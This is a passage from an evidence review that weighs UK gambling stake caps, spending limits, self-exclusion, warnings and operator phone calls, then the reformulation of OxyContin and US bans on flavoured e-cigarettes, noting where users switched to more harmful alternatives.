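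Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that speed limits have much effect. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, a critical review, describes a study of gaming machines in which slower play made no significant difference to how long people gambled, how many bets they made or how much they lost. A maximum bet of $1 reduced all three. This suggests that capping stakes may be more effective than slowing the reels, though the study included too few problem gamblers to show whether they responded differently.

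### The cut in betting-shop stakes

Britain had already cut the maximum stake on gambling machines in betting shops. These machines, called fixed-odds betting terminals, let people bet up to £100 every 20 seconds on roulette-style games, according to LSHTM's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2*. The limit fell to £2 in April 2019.

Losses dropped sharply after the cut. The Christian Institute's *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically* cites official figures of more than £1.1 billion in the year before the cut and £624 million in the year to September 2019. But the old limit still applied for half of that second year. If losses had been steady until the cut, gamblers lost about £550 million of the £624 million under the old limit and only about £75 million in the next six months. That fall would be far greater than the 45% reported in the University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts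 of gambling*. Some of this money may have moved to the same shops' slot games, which already had a £2 limit. Machines in the largest betting chains still took £276 million in the first three months of 2026.

The university also says the cut reduced harm, but a fall in revenue is only indirect evidence of that. Campaigners pointed to calls to the police from betting shops, which fell from 2,907 in 2018 to 1,803 in 2019. According to GGB News' *Reduced Stakes Reduced Calls to Police from Bookies*, only three months of the later period came after the stake cut, and there had been 4,060 calls in 2016. The Gambling Commission also cited falling crime, fewer shops and better links with the police. A 98% cut in the maximum stake very likely prevented some harm, but these figures are weak evidence of how much.

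### The online stake caps

Online slots had no legal limit on stakes until 2025. A £5 cap for all adults took effect on 9 April that year, and a £2 cap for people aged 18 to 24 followed on 21 May. The UK government's *A maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain* justifies the lower cap with evidence of more gambling harm among young adults, who may also be more willing to take risks.

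The stake cap and the speed limit together restrict how quickly someone can lose money. At 1,440 spins an hour and £5 a spin, a player can stake at most £7,200 an hour. If the game pays back 95% of stakes on average, the expected loss is £360 an hour, or £144 under the lower cap for players under 25. At £100 a spin, it would be £7,200. Actual losses can be much higher or lower than the average, but the cap makes a catastrophic loss in one evening much less likely.

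DCMS found that 87% of stakes from accounts that operators had flagged as high-risk were already below £2, so many people with gambling problems could carry on much as before under the caps. They might also place more bets. *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* found more bets on games with lower maximum stakes, although this may partly reflect who chooses those games. The caps could still reduce harm, because about 1% of accounts provided more than 40% of slots revenue, and a small number of very large bets can do a lot of damage.

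### Slots after the caps

Slots revenue in January to March 2026 was £773 million, 12% more than a year earlier, before the caps started. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) shows that players lost 5% less per session (£3.82 instead of £4.01), but revenue rose because the number of sessions grew by 18% to 202 million. In 2021, too, intensity per session fell while total use grew.

This time the number of sessions lasting over an hour fell too, by 12% to 8.9 million. But some companies had changed how they measured sessions, so this is not clearly an improvement on the 2021 result. Suppose a company used to end a session after 30 minutes without a bet and now ends it after ten. If someone plays for 30 minutes, takes a 15-minute break and plays for another 25 minutes, the company would once have counted one 70-minute session but now counts two, of 30 and 25 minutes. Changes like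 this could produce fewer long sessions and more sessions overall without anyone gambling less.

Revenue and the number of spins are more reliable measures because they don't depend on where a session ends. Spins rose by 7% and active accounts by 6%, so spins per account barely changed, but losses per account rose by nearly 6%, before adjusting for inflation. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that over the full financial year, revenue from online casino games, including slots, grew by 14.8% to £5.7 billion, while online betting revenue fell.

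None of this proves that the caps failed. Slots might have grown faster without them. The heaviest losers, whom the caps were meant to help, might also be losing less while everyone else loses more, and an average per account could easily hide that.

Data from licensed companies also miss any bets that moved to illegal sites. *UKGC Study* (2026) describes research for the Gambling Commission that used bank records and found that 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal sites also used licensed ones. Of the people who repeatedly paid illegal sites, 45% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual threshold for problem gambling. People who already use both kinds of site can easily place their small bets on licensed sites and their large bets on illegal ones, which licensed companies would record as a fall in stakes.

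### Measuring harm

National surveys are unlikely to settle whether the caps reduced harm. The Health Survey for England put problem gambling at 0.3% of adults in 2021. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) puts it at 1.0 to 1.5 million adults in Great Britain, or roughly 2% to 3%. Different survey methods are a more likely explanation for the gap than a sudden rise in problem gambling. In November 2026 the UK's statistics watchdog told the Gambling Commission to explain the bias in its own survey more clearly (Tupikova, 2026, *OSR Tells Gambling Commission to Flag GSGB Survey Bias*). DCMS warns that sample size is also a problem, as it was for Norway's surveys.

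The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is evaluating the stake caps and several other recent gambling reforms. Its researchers have surveyed and interviewed gamblers, asked young people to keep diaries, and obtained data from several companies. Sutcliffe (2026), who works on policy evaluation at the Gambling Commission, writes in *Evaluation update* that a report is due by the end of 2026, but cautions that it will not be the definitive verdict on the wider reforms.

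The different caps for younger and older adults offer a good natural experiment. People aged 24 and 25 are much alike, but 24-year-olds can stake only £2 a spin while 25-year-olds can stake £5. If the two groups' losses were similar before May 2025 and then diverged, the lower cap would be the most likely reason. Researchers would need companies' records by age and would have to check whether the 24-year-olds had taken their larger bets to illegal sites.

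## Spending limits, self-exclusion and warnings in gambling

Britain's stake caps apply to every player, including those who have never wanted help. Gambling companies also offer tools that help players stop without changing the games, such as spending limits, self-exclusion, on-screen warnings, enforced breaks and, in a few countries, a phone call. Many are optional, so their effect on a country depends on how many people use them as well as how well they work. A tool that halves its users' losses will do little to reduce heavy gamblers' total losses if only one in twenty of them signs up.

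### Optional limits

A deposit limit caps how much a player can pay into an account over a day, week or month, and a loss limit caps how much the player can lose. Both rely on people making better plans when calm than when trying to win their money back. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025), a review of policies in 30 European countries, explains that limits can be voluntary or mandatory and can cover a single company or a whole national system. Coverage matters because a player with a €500 limit at each of four websites can still lose €2,000.

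Few people set limits unprompted. In *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024) followed 1,504 high-risk customers whom Sweden's state gambling company had tried and failed to reach by phone. Only 5% of them set or lowered a limit in the next four weeks. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest this is because many gamblers think limits are for people with gambling problems, and people with gambling problems often deny having one.

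Players who set limits may already have decided to cut down, so a fall in their gambling is weak evidence that the limit worked. A trial in Finland avoided this problem by showing some online gamblers, chosen at random, a prompt to consider a deposit limit. Those who saw it were much more likely to set one, but over the next 90 days the prompt did not reduce how much people lost, how much they deposited or how many days they gambled. Perhaps many players chose limits well above what they would have spent anyway. McAuliffe and colleagues call the trial arguably the best-designed study in their review.

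Reminders may help people keep to a limit. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* (Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues, 2024) summarises a Norwegian study of players who received a message after using up 80% of their own limit. They then gambled less than similar players who received no message, but the highest spenders' gambling did not change significantly.

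### Norway's mandatory limits

In 2016 Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, became the first in the world to require a loss limit across all its games. Players choose their own limit, up to 20,000 kroner (about €2,000) a month. In 2021 the government extended the rule to Norsk Rikstoto, which runs betting on horse races. Horse-race bettors who don't choose a limit automatically get one of 5,000 kroner. They can lower a limit immediately but must wait two days to raise it, which gives them time to reconsider after losing money.

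*Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) compared the loss limits of 104,413 Rikstoto customers in 2021 with their betting two years later. The risk ratings come from Rikstoto's own software. The table leaves out 262 customers whose limits had risen above the cap because of unused allowances or winnings.

| Monthly limit in 2021 (kroner) | Customers | Median loss in all of 2023 (kroner) | At moderate or high risk in 2023 |
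|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen (5,000 by default) | 15,722 | 1,179 | 4.4% |
| Up to 5,000 | 70,010 | 746 | 2.0% |
| 5,001–12,000 | 6,941 | 8,578 | 20.2% |
| 12,001–20,000 | 11,478 | 21,167 | 46.0% |

Tørdal and colleagues suggest that a cap of 5,000 kroner a month could be a valuable public health measure, but the table is weak evidence for that. Customers who choose low limits may lose less partly because they wanted to gamble less to begin with. A limit of 5,000 kroner a month allows losses of 60,000 a year, yet the median customer in the lowest group lost 746, so the limit probably didn't restrain most of them. The study did not record whether anyone reached their limit. The software also uses loss limits when it rates risk, so some of the association between the two is automatic.

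The figures are more useful for finding people who might need help. They imply that the 18% of customers with limits above 5,000 kroner included about three-quarters of everyone at moderate or high risk.

A mandatory cap certainly limits how much someone can lose with that company in a month. Whether it reduces their total losses depends on how much they then gamble elsewhere. Tørdal and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which most Norwegian players who reached their limit, including high-risk ones, did not move to another site. A cap of 5,000 kroner would stop many more people partway through a month, and it is unclear whether they would be as willing to wait for the next month.

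### Self-exclusion

Self-exclusion is the strongest of the optional tools, because the player asks the company to stop serving them altogether. Sweden has one of the broadest schemes. According to *Who is Getting the Message?*, a single request on the website Spelpaus bars a person from every licensed gambling company in the country, online or in person, for one, three or six months or until further notice. Companies check the Spelpaus register when a customer logs in, about 30 million times a day in total.

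Other places enforce their schemes much less strictly. In the Australian state of Victoria, people who exclude themselves from gambling machines must choose the venues one by one and accept that those venues have no legal duty to keep them out. Massachusetts removes self-excluded people from its casinos and confiscates their winnings.

Studies of people who sign up for self-exclusion are fairly encouraging. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes one in which symptoms of problem gambling had fallen after six months, though by less among the fifth of participants who had tried to break their exclusion. But many participants might have improved without the scheme. McAuliffe and colleagues found only one randomised trial, with 60 online gamblers. A week's exclusion made no significant difference to the time or money they spent gambling two weeks or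 two months later, though it did reduce their desire to gamble. However, a week is very short, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Many people also get around their exclusion. About a third of participants in one multi-venue scheme did so, and the others stayed away mainly because they feared embarrassment. *Self-exclusion from gambling* (Kraus, Loy and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of people in Missouri who had signed up for a lifetime casino ban. An average of six years later, only 13% had not gambled at all. That is a very demanding test, since someone who used to lose a month's wages at the casino and now buys an occasional lottery ticket would fail it.

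Kraus and colleagues compared self-exclusion schemes in seven countries and states and concluded that self-exclusion may help individuals but does not appear able to reduce gambling harm significantly across a population. They did not measure changes in harm, and based their conclusion mainly on low uptake, gaps in coverage and poor enforcement. In Germany, an estimated 5% of people with a current gambling disorder had excluded themselves. In Norway, 1.45% of Norsk Tipping's customers excluded themselves in 2019, most of them for six months or less.

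Sweden's figures are more promising than Kraus and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Its self-exclusion register had 79,700 people on it in August 2022. Hakansson and colleagues report that about 1.5% of Swedes have gambling problems, which would be roughly 120,000 adults. Dividing the two figures would overstate the register's reach because some people on it have no gambling problem, but Sweden has clearly reached a much larger share of people with gambling problems than Germany had. A simple online form that covers every licensed company probably helps. Foreign sites remain a gap, and users interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* wanted international cooperation to close it.

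Some schemes also let a relative or a gambling company request an exclusion without the player's agreement. This could reach people who would never exclude themselves, but exclusion is then no longer optional for the player.

### Pop-up messages and enforced breaks

Some pop-up messages interrupt a game to explain that the results are random. Others, called self-appraisal messages, ask players whether they are spending more than they meant to. McAuliffe and colleagues think the evidence is better for self-appraisal messages than for those about randomness, and that they may work partly by briefly interrupting play.

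The wording of warnings seems to matter less in some experiments than in others. In two studies, players who read reminders about chance made fewer bets and lost less than players who read trivia or saw no message, so the interruption alone can't explain the effect. But in two other experiments, neither a warning about becoming too absorbed in the game nor a message about how long people had been playing reduced the time or money they spent.

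Enforced breaks, the closest gambling equivalent to the break reminders that some laws require from chatbots, can backfire. When researchers made Australian students stop playing blackjack for three or eight minutes, their craving to gamble increased and they felt no less detached from their surroundings. But in card games where the chance of winning gradually fell, a five-second wait between bets led people in Wales to stop sooner and lose less. Perhaps the short wait let them notice that they were losing, while the students spent most of the eight-minute break looking forward to the next hand. People can also easily avoid a long break by switching to another game.

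General information campaigns are even less useful. Velasco, Scattola and colleagues (2021), in *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level*, examined 16 earlier reviews and found that campaigns improve people's understanding of the odds but don't reduce how much they gamble.

### Phone calls to the heaviest losers

Norsk Tipping phones its biggest losers to talk about their losses, whereas commercial gambling companies often treat such customers as VIPs and encourage them to keep playing. Its staff are trained in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons to change. They tell the customer that he or she is among those who lost the most in the past year, ask for a guess at the amount, and offer to give the real figure. Customers typically guess 20% to 60% of what they have lost, according to Jonsson in *New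 research*, an article on the company's website. Staff then suggest a lower limit or a break and can help set it up during the call, which takes six minutes on average.

*Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of these calls that began in 2017. The researchers selected 3,009 people from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most and sorted them into 1,003 groups of three, matched by sex, age and losses. Within each group, they randomly assigned one person to receive a call, one to receive a letter with similar content, and one to receive nothing.

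The researchers measured expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the average share the game keeps) because luck affects actual losses so much that it can hide a change in behaviour.

Over the following year, expected losses fell by 30% after a call, 13% after a letter and 7% with no contact. Compared with no contact, the call reduced expected losses by a further 23 percentage points and the letter by a further 6. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* reports falls of 29%, 15% and 3% respectively after 12 weeks, so the call's effect lasted.

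However, these one-year figures cover only 596 of the 1,003 groups of three. The analysis is "per-protocol", meaning it counts people only if they received what the researchers had planned for them. Norsk Tipping completed calls with 633 of the 1,003 customers it was supposed to phone, and some letters came back undelivered. If either the call or the letter failed, the researchers left out the whole group.

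That weakens the main benefit of randomisation, which is that the groups start out alike. Customers who answer the phone and agree to discuss their gambling may be readier to cut down than those who don't. Nobody phoned the comparison customers, so those who would have ignored a call couldn't be excluded. Matching on age, sex and losses doesn't solve this. Some of the 23-point difference may therefore reflect who took the call rather than the call's effect, and it is hard to say how much. The original trial also compared the full groups of 1,003, which avoids the problem, but the 30%, 13% and 7% figures come from the smaller sample.

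The figures also overstate what a company would achieve by trying to phone everyone. If the call reduces expected losses by 30%, and customers who can't be reached cut their losses by 7%, like those with no contact, then reaching 63% of customers would reduce losses by an average of between 21% and 22%. That is about 15 points more than with no contact, which would still be a large effect for a six-minute conversation.

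Hakansson and colleagues' study in Sweden does little to settle the matter, because it compared 1,420 customers who took a similar call with 1,504 who could not be reached, and left out 241 who answered but did not want to talk. The customers who took the call were therefore probably more willing to change from the start. In the next four weeks, 10% of them set or lowered a limit, against 5% of those who could not be reached, and 11% excluded themselves, against 8%. 18% stopped gambling altogether, against 15%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

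The Norwegian calls seem to have worked largely by persuading people to use tools they already had. Customers who were called were more likely to lower their loss limits, but few gave up gambling and only about 1% wanted details of the helpline. In Finland, an automated prompt also led people to set limits, but they didn't lose less. A conversation about one's own losses is harder to dismiss than a prompt, and the Norwegian customers had much larger losses to cut. A later analysis, *Reaching out to big losers* (Jonsson, Munck and colleagues, 2023), found the strongest effect among the heaviest losers, whom most other tools fail to reach.

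The trial could not detect gambling with other companies. Norsk Tipping has almost 80% of Norway's regulated market, which limits how much gambling could have moved to other legal products, but customers could easily reach foreign sites. Jonsson also writes that the company undoubtedly loses money by making these calls, at least in the short term. A state monopoly can accept that loss more easily than a business whose profits depend on the same customers.

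### How far the research can be trusted

McAuliffe and colleagues' review of 86 studies, which found no tool with unambiguous evidence behind it, sorted the results by type of tool.

| Tool | Studies | Favourable | Mixed | No benefit, or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up messages | 41 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Breaks in play | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Limits, self-exclusion and similar tools | 16 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
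| Information about the odds | 24 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Pop-ups do best in this count, but it gives a laboratory game with 30 students the same weight as a trial with thousands of real customers. Half the studies had 136 participants or fewer. Only 29% followed people beyond the day of the experiment, typically for about two months.

The count would also mislead if researchers had published their successes but not their failures. McAuliffe and colleagues tested for this with a method called z-curve. They converted each study's main result into a z-score, which measures how far the result is from what one would expect if the tool did nothing. By convention, a score above 1.96 is statistically significant. Large studies of effective tools should produce many scores far above 1.96. If the scores instead bunch just above it, there were probably others just below it that nobody published.

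Z-curve uses the pattern of significant scores to estimate what share of all the studies ever run, published or not, had significant results. The main estimate was 31%, compared with 64% of the published studies. But the margin of error ran from 5% to 75%, which includes 64%, so the main analysis does not establish publication bias. The researchers repeated the test 12 times with different choices of which result to use from each study. The published share was higher than the estimate every time, though the gap was statistically significant in only a minority of cases. There is probably some publication bias, but its size is unknown.

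### "Responsible gambling" and public health

Most of these tools belong to an approach that the industry and many governments call "responsible gambling". Companies provide information and ways to stop, and players decide whether to use them. Its supporters argue that most people gamble without serious problems and shouldn't lose a pastime because others can't control their gambling. Strict limits may also push people towards unlicensed sites, which offer no protection.

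Supporters of a public health approach want governments to change the products and how easily people can get them. Kraus and colleagues argue that self-exclusion blames the player's self-control, ignores how companies promote and design their games, and lets the industry deny responsibility when someone is harmed. McAuliffe and colleagues, who are less critical of such tools, also warn that ineffective ones could help companies look responsible and resist stronger rules.

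The low uptake of optional tools favours the public health side. Loss of control is a central feature of gambling disorder, so a system that relies on people to restrain themselves will miss many of those who most need help. But the evidence for restricting supply is weaker than supporters of restriction often imply. Velasco and colleagues conclude that restricting supply works, but they did not formally grade the reviews they relied on, because most would have rated as weak. When South Australia reduced the number of gambling machines allowed per venue, revenue rose. Clune and colleagues found a general lack of evidence on what reduces gambling harm across a population.

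The "responsible gambling" and public health approaches overlap more than their arguments suggest. *'Playing to extinction'*, which takes a firmly public health view, praises Norway's system of accounts and loss limits. A loss limit that players can ignore is a typical "responsible gambling" tool, but requiring one for everyone makes it a public health measure.

Industry funding adds to the distrust. Of the 78 articles in McAuliffe and colleagues' review, 27% had direct funding from the gambling industry and another 26% gave too little information to tell. Almost half had no statement about conflicts of interest. According to the review, existing evidence does not show that industry money affects how researchers design their studies. But companies can still influence the field through their choice of what to fund, such as by paying for research on pop-ups and not for research on removing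 machines. They also hold the betting records that researchers need.

Public money doesn't always solve the problem, because many governments earn revenue from gambling. About a quarter of the government-funded articles received money from agencies funded by gambling revenue. Some of Kraus's team received funding from Bavaria, which runs lotteries, sports betting and casinos, and two of the Finnish researchers received money that originally came from Finland's gambling monopoly. Their article still criticised governments for putting revenue ahead of protecting players.

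## Reformulated OxyContin and bans on vape flavours

Besides spending limits and self-exclusion, another option is to keep a product on sale but change it so that it appeals less to the people most likely to misuse it. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, made its pills hard to crush. About a decade later, several US states banned flavoured e-cigarettes but still allowed tobacco-flavoured ones. Use of the altered product fell in both cases, but some people seem to have switched to something more dangerous, from OxyContin to heroin and from e-cigarettes to cigarettes.

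### A pill that was hard to crush

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996. The pill released the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours and contained up to 80 milligrams of it, compared with at most 10 in Percocet, a common alternative. But people who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once, which gave an intense high and made addiction and overdose more likely.

On 5 August 2010, Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin pill without public notice, and four days later it began shipping a new version. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, explain that the new pill turned gummy when crushed instead of becoming a powder. It cost the same and gave the same pain relief to patients who swallowed it whole. People could still take too many pills, and some found ways to defeat the new coating, though these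 methods took a lot of effort.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade. The timing suggests that the reformulation may have pushed people towards heroin, but states were also monitoring prescriptions more closely and shutting "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids with few questions, and either of these could have had the same effect.

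### Comparing states with more and less misuse

The new pill reached every state at once, so no state could serve as an unaffected comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. In a national survey from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in states with high misuse, such as Rhode Island.

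They checked that the new pill had reduced misuse most where there was most of it to reduce. In the quarter of states with the highest earlier rates, misuse fell by nearly half, while in the lowest quarter it rose slightly. Then they estimated a model that, in simplified form, is:

*heroin deaths per 100,000 = the state's usual level + the national change that year + effect × the state's earlier misuse rate*

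The first term removes lasting differences between states, and the second removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as cheaper heroin. The model estimates the effect separately for each year. The effect was close to zero before 2010, so states with a lot of OxyContin misuse had neither more heroin deaths than other states nor a faster rise in them. The effect grew every year from 2011.

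By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Few states differed by that much. If two states each had five million people and earlier misuse rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, the model would predict about 60 more heroin deaths in the second state that year.

This method could still mislead if something else hit the high-misuse states in 2010, so Alpert and colleagues tested several other explanations. The results changed little when they left out Florida, where the authorities were closing many pill mills. Heroin prices had not fallen further in high-misuse states than elsewhere. Most tellingly, OxyContin misuse predicted a rise in heroin deaths but misuse of painkillers in general did not, a pattern that a policy aimed at all opioids would be unlikely to produce.

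They estimate that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The heroin death rate rose by 101%, and their model predicts that it would have risen by 21% without the new pill. But that prediction is for a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse, and every real state had some. The evidence that the new pill increased heroin deaths is much stronger than the evidence for its exact share of the growth.

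### Fewer pill deaths, more heroin deaths

Evans and colleagues tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as the point where the trend in heroin deaths changed. September 2010, the month after reformulated OxyContin arrived, fit best. Shipments of oxycodone stopped rising in the third quarter of 2010. None of the seven other opioids they checked had a significant downturn then, which makes a general crackdown on painkillers a less likely explanation.

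They also divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the change. Earlier heroin deaths were a rough measure of how easy it was to find a dealer. Heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where both shipments and heroin deaths had been high. In those states, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew slightly faster after the change than before, while in the other three groups they grew more slowly. The difference between the two groups with high oxycodone shipments was statistically significant, so the new pill may have saved some lives where heroin was hard to get.

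Evans and colleagues found no significant change in the national trend of combined heroin and opioid deaths. They conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, but their evidence is also consistent with a modest improvement or worsening. Alpert and colleagues similarly found no reduction in total overdose deaths up to 2013, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

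A change that cuts misuse by 40% can fail to save lives if some users switch to heroin, which is much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people stop misusing a pill that kills two in every 1,000 users a year. If heroin kills 20 in every 1,000, total deaths would stay the same if 100 of those people switched to heroin and the other 900 gave up opioids altogether.

### The years of fentanyl

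Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the state comparison to 2017 and found that the link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths kept strengthening until 2016. From 2013, states with more earlier misuse also had a much steeper rise in deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, and later in cocaine deaths, mostly ones that also involved synthetic opioids. This was the opposite of what defenders of the new pill could reasonably have expected, which was that people already dependent on opioids might switch to heroin, but fewer new people would become dependent and deaths would eventually fall.

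They argue that the new pill led customers to buy from illegal dealers, who then found a cheaper way to supply them. Unlike a pharmacy, a dealer can change what is in the product without telling anyone. Fentanyl got into other drugs too, so the harm may have spread to people who had never misused OxyContin.

Powell and Pacula estimate that by 2017 the new pill had added 11.6 overdose deaths per 100,000 people, more than doubling the national rate. Their estimate for 2013 was only 1.7. The later estimate is hard to take literally because it relies on a comparison with a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse. It also implies that overdose deaths would have fallen after 2010 without the new pill, which the researchers concede may come from extrapolating too far. Fentanyl is so cheap to make and smuggle that it would probably have reached many American cities anyway. The new pill may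 have had more effect on where fentanyl spread first and fastest than on whether it came.

Zhao and Sun (2026) have since applied the same comparison to other outcomes in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*. They found more drug arrests and vehicle thefts in states where misuse had been more common. But they tested many outcomes, including burglary and visits to food pantries, so one or two could look significant by chance.

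### Disputes about the new pill's role

Many people switched to another pill before they turned to heroin. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) studied Opana ER, a strong slow-release opioid that people could still crush. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin was reformulated, offsetting about 41% of the national fall in OxyContin use. In Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, it replaced the lost OxyContin almost one for one, but in Maine and Hawaii only about 3%.

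Opana's maker introduced a crush-resistant version in February 2012, and heroin deaths then rose further in the states where Opana had been popular. Graham and colleagues estimate that if Opana had not been available as a stopgap, heroin deaths would have grown by up to a third less between 2009 and 2016. One reason might be that Opana kept people dependent, or made them more so, until it too became hard to crush. Because manufacturers changed one brand at a time, users could switch to another drug at each step.

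Other researchers doubt that OxyContin mattered so much. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, point out that most opioid pills shipped to West Virginia were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone, so people who disliked the new OxyContin had plenty of alternatives. They found that the shift from prescription opioids to heroin and fentanyl in the state's overdose deaths fitted the date when pill shipments peaked, in the third quarter of 2011, better than the date when the new OxyContin arrived a year earlier.

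The difference in fit was modest, and the study covers one state with no comparison group. It also measured each drug's share of opioid deaths, which can change even when the total doesn't. The model allows only one bend in a trend running to 2020, so the later surge in fentanyl probably affects which date fits best.

The broader evidence gives stronger grounds for doubt. Lundstrom and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and Guth in which most OxyContin users switched to generic oxycodone, and a study of insurance and death records that found no overall effect on overdoses. They also cite *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (2020), which used a national household survey to compare people who had misused OxyContin with people who had misused other prescription painkillers. After the reformulation, the OxyContin group's odds of starting heroin fell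 by 58% relative to the other group's.

Household surveys like this one could miss a real shift to heroin, because they reach few people with very unstable lives, and even a small number of people switching can lead to many deaths. Evans and colleagues describe a survey of people in drug treatment in which about a third had responded to the new pill by changing drugs, and about 70% of those had chosen heroin. Fewer than one in four of all those surveyed had therefore switched to heroin, in a group with unusually serious problems.

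Reformulated OxyContin very likely pushed some people to heroin, because the state comparisons and the monthly timing are hard to explain otherwise. The number of people is much less certain. If Lundstrom and colleagues are right that the general fall in prescription opioids mattered more than the reformulation, people still lost a legal drug and moved to a deadlier illegal one.

### Bans on flavoured e-cigarettes

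E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, and most young people who vape choose fruit, sweet or mint flavours. Massachusetts banned flavoured e-cigarettes in 2019, and New York, New Jersey and Rhode Island followed in 2020. The bans were meant to make vaping less appealing to teenagers while leaving tobacco-flavoured products for adults who had given up smoking. The danger was that some people would instead smoke cigarettes, which are easy to buy and considerably more harmful because they burn tobacco.

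Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*, compared places with and without flavour restrictions, before and after the restrictions took effect. Frequent or daily vaping among high-school students fell by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. It also fell among people aged 18 to 20, but smoking in that group rose. They found no effect on vaping among people aged 21 and over.

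Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024), in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, found larger changes among people aged 18 to 29. Compared with trends in other states, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points. If the bans caused both changes, they added about six daily smokers for every ten fewer daily vapers. Based on those changes alone, the bans reduced harm only if daily vaping is more than about 61% as harmful as daily smoking. Most health authorities think it is far less harmful than that.

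Sales records also suggest that some people replaced vapes with cigarettes. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2023), in *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, estimated that shops sold at least 12 extra cigarettes for each small vaping pod they no longer sold. Sales data don't rely on people reporting their habits accurately, but they don't show who bought the cigarettes, and they miss flavoured vapes bought illegally or in another state.

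In one of the best-known results on flavour bans, Friedman reported in 2021 that the odds of smoking among San Francisco high-school students had more than doubled, relative to other school districts, after the city banned flavoured tobacco products. Liu and colleagues replied in 2022 that the city's students had answered the survey in late 2018, before enforcement began in January 2019. A law can change behaviour before it is enforced, but this timing makes the survey a poor test of the ban.

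The estimates differ partly because the laws differ. San Francisco and Massachusetts also banned menthol cigarettes, an obvious substitute for flavoured vapes, while other places left them on sale. Age matters too, since a 16-year-old who vapes at parties may stop, while a 25-year-old who vapes all day is more likely to want nicotine from another source. Researchers also measure different outcomes, and a ban could reduce daily vaping without changing the number of people who vape at all.

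The effects of the bans are also hard to separate from those of other events. In 2019 an outbreak of lung injuries frightened many vapers, and in December the federal government raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. The pandemic followed within months. Researchers can subtract changes that affected every state equally, but only a few states had bans, so anything unusual in Massachusetts or New York could distort the results. Flavour bans probably reduce vaping among young people, and there is fairly good evidence that they increase smoking among young adults. The evidence about smoking among schoolchildren is less consistent.

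### Existing users and people who have not started

As with a ban, making a product less appealing reduces harm only if the alternatives are safer or hard to reach. The relevant alternative is the one users would choose, which may not be the one a regulator has in mind. States left tobacco-flavoured vapes on sale for adults, but some young adults seem to have preferred cigarettes. Similarly, whether making a chatbot less engaging reduces harm depends on where its users go next.

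The effect also depends on whether someone is already dependent. A person who injects OxyContin every day will go into withdrawal without it, so making the pill harder to crush gives them a strong reason to find another opioid. A teenager who has never tried it has no such need and may never start.

There is some evidence that the new OxyContin helped the second group. *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, a review of research on young people, describes a study in which new cases of OxyContin misuse among 12- to 21-year-olds halved between 2010 and 2012. New misuse of other prescription opioids did not fall in the same way. The new pill is therefore a likely cause, but the finding leaves open whether fewer young people started misusing opioids overall. More encouragingly, adolescents in a national survey of school students became less likely to report ever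 having used heroin after the change, in an analysis that accounted for how common OxyContin misuse had been in each state.

Powell and Pacula are more pessimistic. More people entered heroin treatment for the first time in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common before the reformulation, and Powell and Pacula take this as a sign that the new pill was not preventing dependence. But first-time patients are not necessarily new users. Someone who began misusing pills in 2008, switched to heroin in 2011 and first sought treatment in 2014 would count as a first-time patient, although the new pill came too late to prevent their dependence.

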